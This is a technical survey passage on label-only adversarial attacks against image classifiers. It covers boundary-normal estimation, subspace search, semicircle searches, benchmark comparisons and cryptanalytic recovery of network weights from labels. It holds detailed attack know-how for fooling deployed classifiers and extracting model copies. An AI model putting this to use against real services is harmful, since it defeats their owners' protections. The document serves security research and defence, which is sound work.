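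*ADBA* (2024) avoids most of the remaining binary searches by comparing two patterns without finding exactly where either one crosses the boundary. The attacker tests both at the same distance, and if only one causes a wrong label, that pattern is better. If both do, the attacker reduces the distance until one of them stops doing so. If neither does, the attacker keeps the current pattern.

### Estimating the boundary's normal

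The Boundary Attack discards every step that restores the original label, but those steps also show which way the boundary faces. HopSkipJump, the attack by Chen and colleagues, uses both outcomes. From a point on the boundary, the attacker tests a batch of short steps in random directions. A step that gives a wrong label gets a weight of +1, and one that gives the original label gets −1. The weighted average of the steps estimates the normal to the boundary.

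To work out how accurate this estimate is, assume that the boundary is flat, with a unit normal *n* pointing towards the wrong labels. Let each probe *u* consist of *d* independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Scaling all the probes down to keep them near the boundary would not change the direction of their average.

The weight of a probe is the sign of *n*·*u*. Multiplying the probe by its weight turns it towards the wrong labels, so its component along *n* becomes |*n*·*u*|, which averages √(2/π), or about 0.80. The weight has no relation to the other *d* − 1 components, which still average zero. After *B* probes, each of these components has a typical size of 1/√*B*, so together they have a length of about √(*d*/*B*). The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true normal is the component along *n* divided by the total length:

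cos ≈ √(2/π) / √(2/π + *d*/*B*) = √(*s*/(1 + *s*)), where *s* = 2*B*/(π*d*).

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, *d* is 150,528. With 100 probes, the average has a component of 0.80 along the true normal and a length of about 39 in the other directions. Its cosine with the normal is about 0.021, so this estimate is nearly 89 degrees off.

Xu and colleagues show that with *q* mutually perpendicular probes, the squared cosine averages exactly (2(*q* − 1)/π + 1)/*d*, which again gives about 0.021 in this example. Their formula describes the estimate in Sign-OPT, which uses the same kind of weighted average. The main difference is that Sign-OPT's test points all lie at the same distance from the original, while HopSkipJump's surround the boundary point.

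Even at 89 degrees from the normal, the averaged estimate is much better than a single random direction, which typically has a cosine of only 0.0026 and is as likely to point the wrong way as the right way. Averaging 100 probes makes the cosine eight times larger and almost always gives it the right sign. Much greater accuracy takes many more queries. By the formula, an estimate within 60 degrees of the normal takes about 79,000.

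HopSkipJump therefore uses many rough estimates instead of one good one. After each estimate, the attacker steps from the boundary in the estimated direction, into the region of wrong labels. The step in iteration *t* starts at 1/√*t* of the current distance to the original, and the attacker halves it until the new point has a wrong label. A binary search towards the original then finds a closer boundary point, and the process repeats. The first estimate uses 100 probes, and the number grows in proportion to √*t*. For L-infinity perturbations, the attacker steps along the signs of the estimate's components instead of the estimate itself.

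### Searching fewer dimensions

The number of probes needed to reach a given cosine is proportional to the number of dimensions. An attacker who could search for the normal in 9,408 dimensions instead of 150,528 would need a sixteenth as many queries. With 100 probes, the cosine would rise from 0.021 to 0.082, and an estimate within 60 degrees would take about 4,900 queries.

*QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea by changing how HopSkipJump draws its probes. One version draws random values on a grid of 56 by 56 pixels with three colour channels, 9,408 numbers in all, and enlarges the result smoothly to full size. Another uses only low spatial frequencies, so the probes contain broad patterns and no fine detail. A third finds common patterns in the gradients of other networks, which requires surrogate models. Smooth patterns are a reasonable choice because a network's gradient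 tends to be similar at neighbouring pixels.

This depends on how much of the normal lies in the subspace, the smaller set of directions that the attacker searches. Let ρ be the length of the normal's projection onto the subspace, divided by the normal's full length. Li and colleagues prove that the expected cosine for small, mutually perpendicular probes is *c*·ρ·√(*B*/*n*), where *n* is the dimension of the subspace and *c* is a constant of about 0.80. A random subspace with 9,408 dimensions has a ρ of about 0.25, so the expected cosine is 0.021, the same as in the full space. A subspace helps only if it contains more of the normal than a random subspace of the same dimension would.

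In experiments, Li and colleagues found a ρ of 0.5 in a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions. They give the resulting cosine as around 0.06, but their formula gives about 0.041, which is still twice the full-space value. An attacker would need about four times as many probes to reach 0.041 without the subspace.

The attacker cannot estimate the part of the normal outside the subspace, however many probes it sends. With a ρ of 0.5, the cosine cannot exceed 0.5, and on a flat boundary the closest point reachable with a perturbation in the subspace is twice as far away as the true closest point. If the subspace is orthogonal to the normal, every probe runs parallel to the boundary, and the labels depend only on the boundary's curvature and on any error in locating it.

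For realistic query budgets, this loss need not outweigh the savings. At ρ = 0.5, the full-space estimate becomes more accurate only after about 59,000 probes in one batch. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) found in *GeoDA* that restricting their normal-based attack to low frequencies reduced the L2 norm of its perturbations by about 27 percent, but the benefit had shrunk to about 5 percent by 20,000 queries. A subspace that misses part of the normal would produce this pattern, because more queries reduce the random error but cannot recover the missing part.

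### Choosing the length of a probe

The cosine formula assumes a flat boundary, so long probes can give misleading labels on a curved one. Suppose the region of the original class is a ball of radius *R*. A probe of length δ tangent to the boundary ends about δ²/(2*R*) outside the ball, while the component of a random probe along the normal is typically only δ/√*d*. If δ is much larger than 2*R*/√*d*, nearly every probe lands outside the ball, and the labels carry almost no information about direction. In 150,528 dimensions, 2*R*/√*d* is about *R*/194.

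Sending more probes of the same length doesn't remove errors caused by curvature. Chen and colleagues show that the cosine between the normal and the expected estimate is at least

1 − 9*L*²δ²*d*²/(8*G*²),

where *L* limits how quickly the gradient of the score difference *S* can change and *G* is the length of that gradient. The possible error grows with the square of the probe length, and the factor *d*² is the reason that HopSkipJump makes its probes inversely proportional to the dimension. Their length is the current distance to the original divided by *d*.

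Probes can also be too short, because binary search stops slightly on the wrong-label side of the boundary. If the probes are shorter than the remaining gap, they all return a wrong label. HopSkipJump therefore continues the binary search until the interval is *d*^(−3/2) times the current distance. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this takes about 26 queries.

Even then, the gap can be about as large as a probe's typical component along the normal, so one label is often more common than the other. The attacker corrects for this by subtracting the average weight from each weight. If 70 of 100 probes return a wrong label, the average is 0.4, so the weights of 1 and −1 become 0.6 and −1.4. Without this correction, the more common label would add random noise to the estimate. Rahmati and colleagues use a simpler rule, adjusting the size of the probes until the two outcomes are about equally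 common.

Saving a HopSkipJump probe as an ordinary image file, which has 256 levels for each pixel value, can also round away the probe's changes. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1 and the current image is at an L2 distance of 10 from the original, the probe changes a typical pixel value by about 1/23,000 of a level. When a service accepts only such files, Li and colleagues round each probe before sending it and use the rounded change, not the intended one, in the average.

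### Following a curved boundary

Even an exact estimate of the normal at a boundary point may not give the direction from the original image to the closest boundary point. The two directions are the same when the boundary is flat, but on a curved boundary the normal changes from place to place. GeoDA treats the boundary as flat for one step and then corrects the result. The attacker estimates the normal at a boundary point, returns to the original image, and searches along that direction until the label changes. This gives a new boundary point, where the attacker estimates the normal again.

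The disc classifier illustrates the process, assuming each normal is exact. The sideways ray from (0.3, 0) meets the boundary at a distance of 0.557. The normal there leads to a point 0.432 from the start, and the next two normals reduce the distance to 0.367 and 0.343, close to the minimum of 0.332. If the boundary were flat, one step would have reached the minimum.

Rahmati and colleagues prove that the method converges to the smallest L2 perturbation if the boundary's curvature multiplied by that smallest distance is less than 1. The error from curvature shrinks by a roughly constant factor λ in each iteration, but the error from using a limited number of probes remains. Early estimates can be rough because later iterations correct them, so it is best to multiply the number of probes by λ^(−2/3) each time. With their choice of λ = 0.6, each batch is about 40 percent larger than the last.

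The condition on curvature fails when the region of wrong labels is narrow. If the region is a ball of radius 1 and the original is 3 units from its surface, a ray from the original misses the ball when it is more than about 14.5 degrees off the line to the ball's center. A search along even an exact normal can therefore miss the region. In *CGBA*, Reza, Rahmati and colleagues report that boundaries often have higher curvature in targeted attacks, where the attacker has to reach one particular class.

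A poor estimate of the boundary's normal can lead an attacker to a worse point even when the boundary is flat. If the nearest boundary point is 1 unit from the original input, a search from that input along a direction whose cosine with the true normal is 0.082 reaches the boundary only after about 12 units. That is farther than a boundary point the attacker may already have at 10 units.

CGBA avoids this by searching along a semicircle whose diameter runs from the original input to the current boundary point. The semicircle lies in the plane that contains both points and the estimated normal. Every point on it is at least as close to the original as the current boundary point is. Its two ends have different labels, so the label must change somewhere along it, and the search can't miss the boundary the way a search along a straight ray can.

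If the boundary is flat, the semicircle also finds the boundary point in the plane that is closest to the original. Lines from any point on a semicircle to the ends of its diameter meet at a right angle, so the line from the crossing to the original is perpendicular to the boundary's trace in the plane. In the example with boundary points at 1 and 10 units, the same estimate with a cosine of 0.082 now gives a point at about 7.8 units.

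*SurFree* (2020) does not estimate the normal, because doing so takes many queries. It also searches along semicircles, but it chooses their planes by trying random directions. Reza and colleagues reject the claim that skipping the estimate saves queries, and CGBA found smaller perturbations in their tests.

On a flat boundary, whether it is better to search random planes or estimate the normal first depends on how many queries each plane search takes. While improvements are small, each is proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between the new direction and the normal. The squared cosine averages 1/*d* for a random direction and about 64/*d* for an estimate from 100 probes. If searching a plane takes 10 queries, an attacker with 110 queries can search 11 random planes, for a total of 11/*d*, or estimate the normal and search one plane, for 64/*d*. If it takes only 2 queries, the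 totals for 102 queries are 51/*d* and 64/*d*. By searching random planes, SurFree may also improve the image before a normal-based attack has finished its first batch of probes.

On strongly curved boundaries, the crossing that CGBA finds on the semicircle can be far from the best one, so Reza and colleagues developed a variant called CGBA-H. From the original input, CGBA-H first tries the direction halfway between the estimated normal and the current boundary point. If that doesn't give a wrong label, it halves the angle to the boundary point and tries again. Once a direction gives a wrong label, it uses binary search straight towards the original input.

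### One patch of boundary at a time

Each of these attacks examines only part of the boundary, so it can miss a closer part elsewhere. The Boundary Attack follows a single path, the ray methods measure distances from one original image, and the normal-based methods examine small patches around a series of boundary points. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on the same image, the runs ended at two different perturbations of similar size. Chen and colleagues warn that a targeted HopSkipJump attack may get stuck far from the best solution because it starts from an arbitrary image of the target class.

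Reza and colleagues chose the starting point for targeted attacks by measuring the distance to the boundary in the directions of several images from the target class and taking the closest boundary point. They found that even a few images made the attacks considerably more effective. Another attack, TtBA, uses signs of high curvature to detect when it may be stuck, according to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*.

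At the end of an attack, the attacker has found one point near the original image with a wrong label, but still has only a rough idea of which way the boundary faces there. Rahmati and colleagues counted 42 iterations of HopSkipJump in 20,000 queries on ImageNet images. The last batch would have had about 650 probes, which by the flat-boundary formula puts the estimated normal about 87 degrees from the true one. To attack a second photograph with any of these methods, the attacker has to start again from a new boundary point.

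## Experiments on single images: perturbation size against queries spent

A typical experiment on label-only attacks starts with a trained network and a few hundred images that it classifies correctly. Researchers choose a norm and a query budget, then run the attack on each image separately. Some researchers report the mean or median size of the perturbations when the budget runs out. Others fix the largest perturbation they will accept and report how often the attack succeeds within the budget.

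These experiments show that labels alone are enough to find barely visible changes to a single input. They don't test universality or transfer.

### From a million queries to a few thousand

Brendel and colleagues measured each perturbation by its squared L2 norm divided by the number of pixel values, and took the median over 250 ImageNet images. On VGG-19, an ImageNet network, the median was 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ for the Boundary Attack, 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool, and 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ for an attack by Carlini and Wagner. The last two are white-box attacks; DeepFool repeatedly treats the boundary as flat and steps to it. The Boundary Attack may have beaten Carlini and Wagner's attack partly because Brendel and colleagues left the settings at their defaults. DeepFool found smaller perturbations than the Boundary Attack on all three ImageNet networks.

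With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the figure for VGG-19 corresponds to an L2 norm of about 0.21. On the 0 to 255 scale, this is a typical change of 0.14 levels per pixel value, most of which would be lost to rounding if the perturbed image were saved as an ordinary image file.

On ResNet-50, full convergence took an average of 1.2 million queries per image over 20 images, while DeepFool needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations.

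Later attacks work with thousands of queries. Xu and colleagues compared their attacks with 13 earlier ones on 1,000 ImageNet images. The target models were Inception-v4, which takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, and the Swin Transformer, which takes 224 by 224. The table gives the mean L2 norm of the perturbation for some of the attacks after 2,000 or 10,000 queries. ARS-OPT-S is a version of ARS-OPT that draws its probes from patterns of 56 by 56 pixels, and PARS-OPT also uses gradients from two surrogate models.

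| Attack | Extra help | Inception-v4, 2,000 | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin, 2,000 | Swin, 10,000 | Inception-v4, targeted, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | none | 44.5 | 11.7 | 45.9 | 10.6 | 33.0 |
| Sign-OPT | none | 48.2 | 8.8 | 53.4 | 9.9 | 27.5 |
| ARS-OPT | none | 46.6 | 9.3 | 41.9 | 7.2 | 24.0 |
| QEBA | fewer dimensions | 16.5 | 3.7 | 31.1 | 7.0 | 18.0 |
| CGBA-H | fewer dimensions | 15.1 | 4.1 | 29.2 | 7.8 | 20.0 |
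| ARS-OPT-S | fewer dimensions | 25.0 | 3.9 | 23.0 | 4.0 | 15.4 |
| PARS-OPT | two surrogates | 9.9 | 3.1 | 12.7 | 3.2 | 17.2 |

A perturbation with an L2 norm of 44.5, spread evenly over an Inception-v4 input image, changes each pixel value by about 22 levels out of 255, while one with a norm of 3.7 changes it by about 2. On both networks, ARS-OPT-S did as well with 4,000 queries as HopSkipJump did with 10,000.

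In the untargeted attacks, searching a smaller space contributed more to this gain than momentum, the new element in ARS-OPT. Without the smaller search space, ARS-OPT did slightly worse than Sign-OPT on Inception-v4 after 10,000 queries, but clearly better on the Swin Transformer. QEBA, from 2020, still had the smallest mean perturbation on Inception-v4 of any attack without surrogates.

The Boundary Attack, using 1.2 million queries, found much smaller perturbations than newer attacks find with 10,000. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a ResNet-50 with 10,000 queries per image. The median L2 norm was 3.4 for HopSkipJump and 1.8 for their own attack. The Boundary Attack's median on ResNet-50 was about 0.12, some 14 times smaller than the better of these. Newer attacks reach a barely visible perturbation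 with far fewer queries, and researchers usually stop them there.

### Success under a fixed limit

An attacker who only needs a perturbation below a set limit can stop at the first one that fools the classifier. *ADBA* uses an L-infinity limit of 0.05, or about 13 on the 0-255 pixel scale. The attack compares two sign patterns by testing both at the same distance, and most of its efficiency depends on choosing that distance well.

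Suppose the boundary distances of the two patterns are independent draws from one distribution. If the attacker tests both patterns at the median, each has an even chance of causing a wrong label, so the chance that exactly one does is one half. That result settles the comparison. If both or neither cause a wrong label, the attacker moves to the median of the remaining range and tries again. This takes two attempts on average, with two queries each, or four queries in total. In the experiments the average was between 3.4 and 3.9, probably because some comparisons end after two queries when neither pattern beats the current best. A binary search for one pattern's exact distance, as in RayS, takes about ten queries.

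With a budget of 10,000 queries, the median-based version of ADBA succeeded on at least 99.3 percent of the 1,000 images tested on each of six ImageNet networks. It averaged from 198 queries on VGG-19 to 686 on ResNet-50. RayS succeeded nearly as often but averaged 470 to 1,244 queries. HopSkipJump, OPT and Sign-OPT succeeded on only 9 to 43 percent of the images, depending on the attack and the network.

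Those low rates partly reflect the choice of norm. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, observed that attacks that estimate gradients tend to be better at minimizing perturbation size, while those that don't tend to do better under a fixed limit, especially an L-infinity limit.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses the same limit but focuses on where the search begins. RayS and ADBA start by raising every pixel value. The paper's attack, DPAttack, builds its starting pattern from the original image without using any queries. It measures how strongly each spatial frequency varies across small blocks of the image, generates random noise with the same mix of frequencies, and uses the signs of that noise as the pattern.

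The starting pattern is based on the idea that networks are most sensitive to the frequencies in which natural images vary most. Measurements on ResNet-50 support this for colour, with correlations above 0.9, but not for brightness, where the correlation was 0.03. Even so, the pattern reached ResNet-50's boundary at an average L-infinity distance of 0.078, close to the limit of 0.05, compared with 0.354 for ADBA's starting point.

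This head start matters most when queries are scarce. In a test on 200 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, DPAttack succeeded on 55 percent of the images within 50 queries, and ADBA on 22.5 percent. By 1,000 queries, the rates were 97.5 and 93.5 percent. A version with a preset block size succeeded on 20.5 percent of the images within five queries.

### Evolution and compressed images

An attacker can also search for small perturbations without modeling the boundary's shape. In their 2026 workshop paper *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, Duwe, Münz and Hoos introduced DACES, an attack that adapts a general-purpose search method, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES).

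In each generation of CMA-ES, DACES draws 23 random perturbations from a normal distribution and ranks them by L2 norm, with a heavy penalty for any that leave the label unchanged. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the better half, giving the best perturbations the most weight. It also adjusts the distribution's spread in each dimension, so that the next generation varies most where variation is useful.

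The full method tracks how every pair of dimensions varies together. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that would take a table of almost 23 billion numbers, so DACES tracks the spread in each dimension separately. On ImageNet it also searches among much smaller images and enlarges the result.

The search starts at the unmodified image and widens until at least one perturbation changes the label. After that, DACES saves queries by using the size of each perturbation, which the attacker can compute without querying the network. While the population is far from the boundary, DACES queries only the smallest perturbation in each generation. Closer to the boundary, it queries roughly the smallest quarter to third, and eventually all 23. This allowed 80 percent more generations for the same query budget.

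Duwe and colleagues gave each attack 30,000 queries on 200 images per network and added up the perturbation sizes over the whole run, so a lower total is better. Across seven ImageNet networks, DACES averaged about 146,000, ahead of HopSkipJump at 186,000. But the best attack varied by network. On ViT, a vision transformer, CGBA-H's total was less than half that of DACES. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, DACES had a worse average than both CGBA-H and HopSkipJump in the paper's results, although the researchers say in the abstract that it had the best.

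The smallest perturbation that any of five attacks found for each ImageNet image had a mean L2 norm of 1.44. Without DACES, the mean was 2.26, so even together, the four established attacks had often missed a much closer part of the boundary.

Khine and colleagues also restricted the search, but with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it. Their attack runs CGBA's semicircular search on the codes instead of the pixels. To make each query, it reconstructs one image from the altered code and another from the original code, then adds the difference between them to the original image. Taking the difference cancels most of the autoencoder's reconstruction errors.

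On a ResNet-50 and 200 images, this reduced the mean L2 norm from HopSkipJump's 29.0 to 7.3 after 1,000 queries, and from 4.7 to 2.4 after 10,000. On ViT, the new attack produced smaller perturbations than CGBA after 1,000 queries (11.0 against 13.2) but larger ones after 10,000 (3.1 against 1.7). GeoDA's restriction to low frequencies also helped less as the number of queries grew.

However, the new attack also won on ViT at 10,000 queries by measures of visual similarity. It scored 0.996 on structural similarity, where 1 means identical images, against 0.993 for CGBA. Which attack is better therefore depends on whether the attacker cares about L2 distance or appearance.

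### Why figures from different papers rarely match

The L2 and L-infinity results can't be ranked together. A perturbation that changes every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.05, the maximum ADBA allows, has an L2 norm of 19.4. Xu and colleagues count an attack on an image of that size as successful only if the L2 norm is below about 12.3, so they would count this perturbation as a failure even if it succeeded under ADBA's limit.

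Average query counts can be misleading even within one paper, because researchers often leave out failed attacks, and an attack that succeeds only on easy images will then have a low average. In the ADBA experiments on ResNet-50, HopSkipJump averaged 1,220 queries and RayS 1,244, but HopSkipJump succeeded on 12.7 percent of the images and RayS on 98.8 percent.

A median query count can hide images that need far more queries than most. When DPAttack was allowed up to 40,000 queries per image against a large CLIP model (a network trained on images and text), it succeeded on every image with a median of 103 queries but a mean of 1,555. The choice between mean and median can also change how attacks rank by perturbation size. In Khine and colleagues' tests on VGG-16 after 10,000 queries, CGBA had the smallest median of six attacks, at 1.4, but the second-largest mean, at 3.6, because it did very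 well on most images and badly on a few.

The same attack can also get different results on nominally the same network. ADBA needed an average of 686 to 769 queries on ResNet-50 in its own paper, depending on the version, but 249 in the DPAttack paper under the same L-infinity limit. The papers used different images and budgets, and perhaps different trained copies of ResNet-50.

Results also vary with the starting image, especially in targeted attacks. Xu and colleagues controlled for this by giving every method the same starting image for a given class.

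The largest differences may come from what the attacker knows. PARS-OPT's perturbations after 2,000 queries were about a fifth the size of ARS-OPT's on Inception-v4, but PARS-OPT had two trained surrogates, including one of a closely related design. Khine and colleagues' attack requires an autoencoder already trained on ImageNet. Suya and colleagues found that researchers sometimes compare a new attack with older ones that have less information. When they gave surrogate models to one such older attack, the newer attack's claimed advantage no longer held.

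Published attacks that get more information from the classifier aren't always stronger. Suya and colleagues adapted existing methods to services that return scores for only the top few classes. This gave the best results yet in that setting, but they were still worse than those of attacks that see only the label. Researchers have spent far more effort on label-only attacks, so published success rates partly reflect how much work has gone into each setting.

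Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, tried to remove some of these differences by reimplementing 29 query-based attacks in one code base. They tested these and 30 transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, in 14,950 evaluations. CISA was the strongest of the label-only attacks they tested. The benchmark covers attacks published from 2017 to 2023, so it doesn't show how the methods of 2025 and 2026 rank.

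Zheng and colleagues' findings about targets will probably remain valid longer than their ranking of attacks. Images far from the decision boundary took more queries with every attack they used. Two newer designs, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, resisted query attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, which the researchers link to smoother decision boundaries. Testing an attack only on older networks or on images near the boundary will therefore underestimate how many queries it needs on other targets.

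### Targeted attacks and hardened models

Targeted attacks, which must produce a wrong class chosen in advance, are much harder than untargeted ones. After 10,000 queries on Inception-v4, the targeted perturbations in the table are between 2.6 and 5.6 times as large as the untargeted ones. Even after 20,000 targeted queries, ARS-OPT-S reached a mean L2 norm of 7.4, nearly twice its untargeted result after 10,000.

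Part of this gap comes from the greater distance to the chosen class rather than the lack of information. On VGG-19, targeted perturbations were 5.8 times as long as untargeted ones for the Boundary Attack, and still 3.2 times as long for Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack.

Defensive distillation is a defence that retrains a network so that its gradients nearly vanish. It defeated a simple gradient-based attack in Brendel and colleagues' tests, but the Boundary Attack's typical perturbation grew by only 8 percent on handwritten digits and about 50 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

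Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images with their correct labels, is a more effective defense. Within 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on about half of the ImageNet images against an adversarially trained WideResNet, compared with more than 95 percent against an ordinary ResNet-50. The two networks also differ in design, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference. Duwe and colleagues found that DACES's total perturbation score was 57 to 62 percent higher on three adversarially trained networks than on their ordinary counterparts. Those networks also used larger images, on which the same average change per pixel value gives an L2 norm about a third larger.

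The protection from adversarial training can be very uneven across images and attacks. After 10,000 queries, the mean L2 norm of HopSkipJump's perturbations was 11.2 on an adversarially trained ViT, compared with 4.6 on an ordinary ViT. The mean for Khine and colleagues' attack hardly differed between the two models (3.3 and 3.1), and its median fell from 2.9 to 1.7 with adversarial training. When their attack was targeted, the mean rose from 6.3 to 17.1, although half of the images needed a perturbation of 11.2 or less.

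## Recovering a whole network from its labels

An attack on a single image explores only a small part of the decision boundary, and the attacker has to start again for the next image. Cryptographers instead aim to work out all of a network's weights from its labels, which would give them the complete boundary. They treat the weights as a secret key and the queries as messages chosen to reveal it. Recovering the weights is possible for some small networks because their boundaries have a very regular shape.

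### Flat pieces and bends

A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, called the bias. If the result is positive, the unit outputs it (the unit is on); otherwise it outputs zero (the unit is off). As long as no unit switches between on and off, the network's scores are linear functions of its input, so the boundary, where the top two scores tie, is flat.

When a unit switches, the formula changes and the boundary bends. The boundary stays continuous because the unit's output is zero when it switches, so the scores don't jump. Apart from corners where a third class takes over, the boundary bends only where the sum inside some unit is zero.

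Consider a network with two inputs and three units:

a = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂)

b = max(0, x₁ − 1)

c = max(0, −x₁ − 1)

The network returns class 1 if a + b + c is greater than 1 and class 0 otherwise. The boundary runs up the line x₁ = −2 to (−2, 1), then through (−1, 1) and (1, 0) to (2, −1), and down the line x₁ = 2. It bends at each of these four points. To find a bend, the attacker locates two points on the same flat piece by binary search, extends the line through them, and queries along it until the boundary leaves that line.

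Unit a switches at (−2, 1) and (2, −1). The line through these points is x₁ + 2x₂ = 0, so the unit's weights are in the ratio 1 to 2 and its bias is zero. The attacker can't tell from queries whether the weights are 1 and 2 or 10 and 20, and doesn't need to, because a network with the larger weights gives the same labels if it divides the unit's output by ten.

But the attacker needs to know which bends belong to the same unit. With two inputs, the attacker can't tell from labels at the bends alone, because each bend is a point and any two points lie on a line. With three inputs, each bend is a line. Two lines from the same first-layer unit lie in a common plane, while lines from different units almost never do. The same test works in higher dimensions.

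The attacker also needs the sign of the unit's weights, which determines the side of the line on which the unit is active. Units with weights (1, 2) and (−1, −2) have the same line but are active on opposite sides of it. The attacker can tell them apart by comparing the decision boundary's normals on the two sides. At (2, −1), the normal on the inactive side is (1, 0), which comes from unit b alone. On the active side it is (2, 2), which is (1, 0) plus unit a's weights. The squared cosine between the normal and (1, 2) is higher on the active side at both (2, −1), where it is 0.9 versus 0.2, and (−2, 1), where it is 0.8 versus 0.2.

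A unit in a deeper layer switches along a surface that is bent as a function of the network's inputs but flat as a function of the previous layer's outputs. An attacker who has recovered the earlier layers can express each bend in terms of those outputs, so the attack proceeds one layer at a time.

### From four units to hundreds

Earlier attacks of this kind read the network's raw scores, where a switching unit shows up directly as a change of slope. The papers describing those attacks treated returning only labels as a defence. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, Asiacrypt 2024) showed that labels can be enough. It assumed that the attacker knows the network's architecture and can send any real-valued input, and that the network has only two classes and computes with 64-bit numbers.

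Their attack uses the flat pieces instead of the bends. It recovers the linear formula behind many pieces, guesses which formulas correspond to particular units being on, and solves for the weights. It then discards wrong guesses by checking the resulting networks against the original. The attack took about 107 million queries on a network with 25,120 inputs, four hidden units and 100,489 parameters. All but nine of those parameters were weights between the inputs and the hidden units. For networks with two hidden units, trained to tell apart two kinds of digit or two kinds of CIFAR-10 photograph, it took between 1.1 and 5.1 million queries.

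All these attacks finished within several hours on a single processor core, but the method can't handle many more units. The computation grows roughly as *n*·2^(*n*²+*n*+*k*) for *n* units in *k* hidden layers. That is about 8 million steps for four units in one layer and more than 10³⁴ for ten.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, removed this exponential growth by using the bends. Their attack, presented at Eurocrypt 2025, allows any number of classes but otherwise makes similar assumptions. They targeted a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs, 832 units in four hidden layers, and 935,370 parameters.

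To find a unit's sign, the attack follows the decision boundary in both directions from a bend caused by the unit and measures the distance to the next bend caused by a later layer. That next bend tends to be closer on the side where the unit is on, because the unit then adds to the changes that reach later layers. A single comparison is often wrong, so the attack takes a majority vote over at least 100 bends in the first and last hidden layers and 1,000 in the middle two. This gave the correct sign for all 832 units.

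Carlini and colleagues showed that the separate steps work, but left a complete black-box attack to later research. They calculated the boundary's normals from the network's actual weights rather than from labels alone, skipped the work of sorting bends by unit, and assumed at each layer that all earlier layers were known perfectly. With these shortcuts, recovering the weights up to sign took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and recovering the signs took another 8.5 hours. They gave no total number of queries.

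The claim that the number of queries grows only polynomially has an exception. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, note that a unit that is always on never causes a bend, so the attacker can't recover its weights this way, and ignoring the unit causes errors in every later layer. In trained networks, they found units that switch so rarely that the number of queries needed to observe a switch grows exponentially with depth. They recover such a unit's effect from bends in the next layer. Because the unit always outputs its sum, its weights combine with those of the next layer into a single linear formula.

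### Attacks that use only labels

Sorting the bends was the main practical obstacle. Carlini and colleagues' method compares every pair of bends, using about twice as many vectors per comparison as the layer has inputs. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, found that four vectors are enough. The normals on the two sides of a bend, suitably scaled, differ by a multiple of the unit's weights, as (2, 2) and (1, 0) do in the small network. The weights therefore lie in the plane that contains both normals. If two bends come from the same unit, their planes share this direction, so the four normals span only three dimensions.

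An even faster test works in wide layers. The attacker subtracts from one normal its component along the other. The remaining vector points almost exactly along the unit's weights, so the attacker only has to compare two directions. This test sorted 2,000 bends in about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the older method.

The table shows what Chen, Tang and colleagues recovered. The first network, which they trained on handwritten digits, has 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 units. LeNet-5 is a small digit-recognition network from the 1990s. The last network has the same design as the one Carlini and colleagues attacked.

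| Target | Recovered | Queries | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-input network, layer 1 | 64 of 64 units | 21 million | 0.05 |
| 64-input network, layer 2 | 64 of 64 units | 1.8 billion | 4.2 |
| 64-input network, layer 3 | 26 of 64 units | 4.9 billion | 6.6 |
| LeNet-5, both convolutional layers | all weights | 2.1 billion | 12.7 |
| 3,072-input network, layer 1 | 256 of 256 units | 7 million, plus white-box help | 6.4 |
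| 3,072-input network, layer 2 | 238 of 256 units | 7 million, plus white-box help | 4.2 |

In these results, the researchers recovered the fully connected networks' weights only up to sign. For the 3,072-input network, they also used white-box gradients to find the bends, so a real attacker would need far more queries than reported.

LeNet-5's convolutional layers apply the same small sets of weights at every position in the image, so the attacker can combine information about those weights from bends at different positions. The two layers together have only 2,550 weights, excluding biases, so the attack used more than 800,000 queries per weight.

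The first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks followed a month later. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, replaced the walk along the boundary with a comparison of cosines like the one in the small example, corrected for distortion from earlier layers. The comparison needs no extra queries because the attacker has already measured the normals. In a test with exact measurements on a network with layers of 128 units, it found 506 of 510 signs from 50 bends per unit, while the walking method found 337 from the same bends.

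The networks in the complete attack were trained on digits or small pictures of clothing and had four or six hidden layers of only 16 units each. The six-layer attacks used 400,000 bends per network. They recovered every unit except those that are never or almost never on, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98 percent of 100,000 random inputs. By then, Carlini and colleagues had added a complete black-box demonstration to their paper, but on a network whose weights were artificially constructed, not trained.

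### What an attacker could do with an exact copy

An exact copy turns black-box access into white-box access. Chen, Dong and colleagues call such a copy a perfect substitute and give adversarial attacks as one of its uses. The attacker can compute gradients on it, build a universal perturbation from thousands of images, and measure the fooling rate on thousands more without sending the target another query. The fooling rate still depends on the shape of the boundary, but it would be exactly the same on the target as on the copy, which an approximate surrogate can't guarantee.

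Extraction is therefore worthwhile only for an attacker who wants to attack many inputs. The 1.8 billion queries for the second layer of the 64-input network would be enough to attack about 180,000 separate images at 10,000 queries each.

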